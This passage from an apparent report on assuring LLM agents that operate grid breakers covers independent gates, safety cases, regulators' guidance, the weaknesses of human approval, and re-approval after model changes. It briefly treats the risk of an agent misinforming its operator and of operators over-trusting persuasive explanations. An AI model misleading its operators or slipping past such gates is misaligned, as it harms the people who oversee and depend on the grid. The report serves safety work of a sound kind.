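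Independent evidence also has to be current when the action happens. Zheng and colleagues ran 36 tests in which another program changed the data after the last check but before the agent's action. Every gate that relied only on language models' verdicts let through the same 12 unsafe actions. A database that tested all the conditions as part of the write allowed no unsafe actions in the full set of 216 tests. A grid has no exact equivalent of this combined check and write, so the gate still needs its margin for the breaker's delay.

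Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, notes that a documented check may not have been independent. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, the second nurse often just confirmed what the first had found, because the rule required two signatures and staff were short of time. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A gate that compares the agent's flow reading with a stored copy of the same reading would also satisfy a rule requiring two checks, but line B could still overload.

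## Judging whether the evidence is enough for deployment

When a grid operator considers putting the three-line agent into service, the operator may already have a proof about the gate, a clean test record, a safety envelope and a set of independent meters. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to justify deployment. In high-risk industries, engineers argue that it is in a safety case, a document that explains why a system is acceptably safe for one particular use.

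### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim that is narrow enough to check, such as "During a planned outage of line A, the agent's commands will not overload a line or expose the maintenance crew to a live line." A claim like "The agent is safe" is too vague. The case then lists the hazards. For each one, it gives the evidence and the main assumption behind that evidence, and names a person who will notice if the assumption stops being true.

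The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, whether the human role is realistic, and how the operator will detect misuse or declining performance after deployment. These questions are also a useful checklist for other industries.

The table gives a short case for the three-line agent. It uses the earlier envelope, in which demand rises by at most 15 MW a minute and the gate lets line A open only at 165 MW or less.

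| Hazard | Evidence | Status | Main assumption | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A overloads B or C | Proof that the gate sends the command only at 165 MW or less, with B and C in service | Proved | Every breaker command goes through the gate | Control engineer, alerted if a breaker moves without a gate record |
| Demand rises while A is out | Calculation that the fallback works from 180 MW | Proved for the model | Demand rises by at most 15 MW a minute, and the crew gets clear in four minutes | Shift operator, alerted if demand rises faster |
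| A meter or line limit is wrong | Comparison with independent meters, and inspection of all three lines | Measured | The two sets of meters don't share a fault | Maintenance engineer |
| The crew starts work while A is live | Crew members test the line for voltage before touching it | Assumed | They do this every time | Crew supervisor |
| The agent misinforms the operator | 500 simulated outages with no misleading report | Measured: below 0.6%, with 95% confidence | The simulated outages resemble real ones, and the graders notice misleading reports | Analyst who reviews a sample of real runs |

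"Proved" applies only to the evidence in that row, not to the assumption beside it.

The table also shows where more work would help. Suppose the operator estimates that, for a given outage, there is a 0.5% chance that a line limit is dangerously wrong, a 0.1% chance that demand rises faster than assumed, and a 0.1% chance that the crew skips a voltage test when it matters. In the worst case these add up to 0.7%. Another inspection of the lines would reduce that figure, but a better proof of the gate wouldn't. Adding worst cases is crude, and Zheng and colleagues' research agenda for AI in physical systems lists how to combine different kinds of evidence as an unsolved problem.

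### What authorities ask for

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that systems such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The reasons given are that AI can be unreliable and can invent plausible data. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the voluntary guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

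The three-line workflow arguably follows this advice, because the agent asks to open line A but the gate determines whether that is safe. The workflow fits less well with other parts of the guidance. CISA and its partners want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also prefer sending data out of the control network over giving an AI system lasting access to that network. An agent that operates breakers without a person's approval goes against this guidance, however good its gate is.

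The agencies also recommend setting thresholds for going back to conventional systems. For example, the grid agent might lose its ability to switch lines whenever two meters that should agree differ by more than 5 MW.

Aviation regulators are writing more detailed rules but haven't finished them. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period has since closed. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency's responses were still pending and a second proposal, for specific areas of aviation, was yet to come. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest AI concept paper, which extends its guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be in another place or not present at all.

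In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that the industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI. Aircraft designers normally derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and show that the design meets it, but nobody can trace the thousands of weights in a neural network to requirements in this way. The FAA expects its existing regulations to cover AI that does not change during use, because they require any equipment to do its job and any failure to have acceptable effects. It lacks guidance on how to show that an AI system complies, so for now it decides this project by project. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

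A joint standard for machine learning in aircraft equipment, ARP6983/ED-324, may supply part of the missing method. It comes from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, and its committee dates from 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

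For nuclear power, *GURU* summarises two documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to a 2024 assessment of gaps in the rules, physics-based models are expected in roles that matter for safety, and AI can fail in several ways, including on rare inputs and on inputs unlike its training data. A rule proposed in 2026 for microreactors anticipates autonomous operation. This summary is a second-hand account from a company that builds such systems, and neither document amounts to approval of an LLM in a reactor's controls.

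### How much authority an LLM should have

CISA and its partners come close to saying that LLMs should have no part in safety decisions. They point out that an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, that its reasons are hard to audit, and that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. They also advise operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job. For a routine outage of line A, a short script that cuts the flow, waits and opens the breaker would be much easier to verify than an agent. The argument for an LLM therefore depends on unusual requests that nobody has scripted.

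EASA notes that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't, so keeping AI out can also leave operations less safe than they could be. People who want to exclude LLMs should reconsider if agents behind gates handle unusual requests with fewer accidents than experienced operators do, over a long enough period to rule out luck.

A second view is that AI may propose actions as long as something else decides whether they are safe. *GURU* turns this into five requirements, which would apply to the three-line grid as follows:

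- **R1, a validated reference decides.** A tested power-flow model, not the agent, determines whether B and C will stay within their limits.
- **R2, an independent check at run time.** The gate examines every command that could affect safety before it reaches a breaker.
- **R3, explicit handling of uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.** If demand is outside the range the model was tested on, the gate refuses the outage.
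- **R4, a human who can override the system.** The operator can stop the agent and take over.
- **R5, a documented lifecycle.** The company records each version, its tests and its changes.

A model's confidence in its own answer can count as evidence for R3 but can't satisfy R1 or R2, because a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen.

GURU's design is stricter than the one in the three-line example. Its language models translate a person's request into a structured form and help people review evidence, while narrower trained models propose the actions. Even behind a gate, an LLM that chooses its own tool calls has more freedom than GURU's language models.

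The paper's abstract also overstates official support for the pattern. It says nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" it, but according to the introduction, the sources include a proposed rule, concept papers and a draft standard, and don't form a single certification regime. GURU's strongest results come from fluid-dynamics simulation and space operations, while several of the mechanisms are still research targets in reactor control.

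The main weakness of this view is that a gate can stop only the hazards somebody has written down. If accident investigations repeatedly found that a correctly working gate had allowed a harmful action because its rules left out the hazard, supporters would have good reason to give agents less authority.

A third view is that statistical evidence is enough where failures are recoverable, meaning that someone will notice the mistake and reverse it before it does harm. An agent that drafts monthly outage schedules may get one in 200 wrong, but an engineer can correct the error before anyone touches a breaker. Proving this agent safe would take a lot of work and prevent little harm.

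Regulators accept part of this argument. The FAA wants companies to gain experience on drones and experimental aircraft, and to start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the European agency as supporting "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Both regulators match the amount of evidence to the risk, but neither says that a clean test record is enough by itself.

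Whether a failure is recoverable can depend on how many agents fail together. If one agent wrongly cancels a maintenance outage, the work is delayed. If a hundred sites use the same model and all cancel maintenance in the same week, the backlog may become dangerous. Supporters of statistical evidence should ask for more evidence if supposedly recoverable mistakes go unnoticed or happen at many sites at once.

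On the three-line grid, each view suits a different job. The relays that automatically disconnect an overloaded line should contain no LLM, because they are the last protection. The agent may propose opening line A if a verified gate checks the proposal. Good test results are enough for drafting schedules. Some jobs fall between these and are harder to judge, such as adjusting generator output every few minutes. Most of the agent's mistakes there would be easy to reverse, but a few could overload a line before anyone noticed, so that job should have a gate too.

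### Human approval as a safeguard

Much of the official guidance relies on people to catch mistakes that the software misses. They can do this only if the mistake is visible, they have time to act and they are still paying attention.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies automated tasks partly by whether the pilot has to supervise them. Under supervised automation, the pilot must be able to recognise a problem and correct it or take over. Under autonomous automation, the pilot has no way to perform the task, so the automation must handle every possible condition itself.

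By this standard, a grid operator who sees only the message "Open line A?" and a green tick isn't really supervising the agent. If the flow meter is stuck, the operator can't tell from the screen. The operator needs to see the independent readings for each line, the predicted loads and the time of each measurement.

Even with a good display, an operator may not respond in time. If demand rises fast while A is out and 200 MW is flowing, B and C can overload before the operator has read the alert and chosen a response, so software has to start the fallback.

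Attention is the hardest of the three to maintain. The FAA warns that more automation increases the potential for over-reliance, and that pilots who seldom perform a task by hand may lose the skill. CISA and its partners warn of the same effects in industrial plants, where operators may miss a danger because the AI missed it. EASA states that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. These warnings draw on long experience with automation, but the documents don't state how often people approve dangerous actions. The research on nurses' double-checks is more direct evidence that a second person can merely confirm the first result, though it doesn't involve AI.

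Improving the agent can make the problem worse, because the operator sees unsafe requests less often. Suppose an operator reviews 20 requests a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe. The operator will see an unsafe request about once every 50 days, after approving roughly a thousand safe ones. If engineers improve the agent so that only one in 10,000 is unsafe, the operator will see one about every 500 days.

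A company can measure how often its operators approve unsafe requests by planting some in a training simulator, which also gives the operators practice at rejecting them. If the operators reject all 60 planted requests, the 3/n bound puts their unsafe-approval rate below about 5%, assuming the trials are independent. Operators will probably be more careful when they know they are being tested than at the end of a night shift, so the true rate could be higher.

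The safety case should give human approval only as much credit as such tests support. It also shouldn't count the approval as an independent check if the operator sees the same readings that the gate uses.

People are more useful for questions the rules don't cover. The FAA notes that pilots manage situations designers didn't anticipate. A grid operator may know that a storm is coming or that the crew is exhausted, and postpone an outage that passes every automatic check. Asking the operator whether tonight is a good time for the outage makes better use of that knowledge than asking them to double-check the automatic calculations.

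### How strong the research is

Published results may be too weak to fill gaps in a company's safety case. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a system best known from medicine. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of those seven is based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

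The reviewers also assessed each study's risk of bias:

| Risk of bias | Studies | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | Large tests with several models and domains, and clearly stated limits |
| Moderate | 14 | Clear methods, but selected test cases and no independent replication |
| High | 12 | Thin tests in one domain, claims without numbers, or an LLM judge with no correct answers to compare against |
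| Not applicable | 6 | No empirical claim about verification to assess |

The review itself has weaknesses. A single reviewer selected the studies, and the team didn't register its methods in advance. Three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well (kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The main search ended in May 2026, so the 38 studies don't include later work such as TwinGridShield.

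A claim with a very low rating may still be true, but a company shouldn't copy the figure into its safety case. AgentSpec's results with coding agents, for example, don't establish how many unsafe breaker commands it would stop. The company has to measure its own gate with its own agent and equipment.

The shortage of studies matters less for proofs, because a correct proof about the gate doesn't need to be replicated. But there is still little evidence on how often deployed gates have the right rules and accurate data, and a safety case depends on both.

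### Approval after a change

A safety case applies to the system that the company tested and analysed, so after any change the company has to decide how much of that work to repeat. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which continues to change. Every new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often a company can update it. Versions of a learning system can't each be approved separately, and the FAA treats this problem as a research topic.

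An LLM whose weights don't change belongs in the "learned" category. But if an agent built on it saves notes from each run and reads them in the next, its behaviour can drift even though the model is the same, so for safety purposes it arguably resembles "learning" AI. A grid operator can avoid this by erasing the notes after every outage, or by treating any change to them as a new version of the agent.

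How much the company has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What usually stays valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | The gate's proof and the envelope | The agent's tests, and tests of whether operators catch its errors |
| New tool | Proofs about existing tools, if the new one can't affect the same equipment | Hazard analysis, the tool's contract, the gate's proof and the agent's tests |
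| Safety rule or line limit | The list of hazards, if the equipment is the same | The envelope, the gate's proof and tests of the rule on known safe and unsafe runs |
| Gate's code | The hazards, the written rules and the envelope | The gate's proof and its tests on real equipment |

The gate's proof still holds when the model is replaced, but human approval may become less reliable. If the new model writes more persuasive explanations, operators may approve more of its mistakes. The first row therefore includes retesting the operators.

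Small changes to a rule can have large effects. Suppose an inspection finds that line B's limit is 90 MW instead of 100 MW. With A out, B and C can now carry only 180 MW together, because they share the flow equally. The fallback then works from 160 MW, and the agent may open A only at 145 MW or less. If an engineer corrected the limit in the database but left the gate's threshold at 165 MW, the flow could reach 200 MW before A closed again. Line B would then carry 100 MW, 10 MW over its limit.

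The company also needs to know when a change has happened. A provider can replace a model without changing its name, so the contract should require the provider to give notice of changes and maintain access to the approved version. CISA and its partners recommend that contracts require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products, and that operators keep control over when to switch those features off.

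They also recommend testing on separate equipment before moving to the live system. The new model could then run alongside the old one for a month, with the gate recording its proposals but not sending them. At 20 runs a day, this would produce 600 runs. If all were clean, the 3/n bound would put the rate of unsafe proposals below 0.5%. But the grid responds only to the old model's commands, so once the two models choose different actions, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the new model would have done. The company has to replay those cases in a simulator. Until the replays are finished, the new model can advise the operator but shouldn't be able to open a line.
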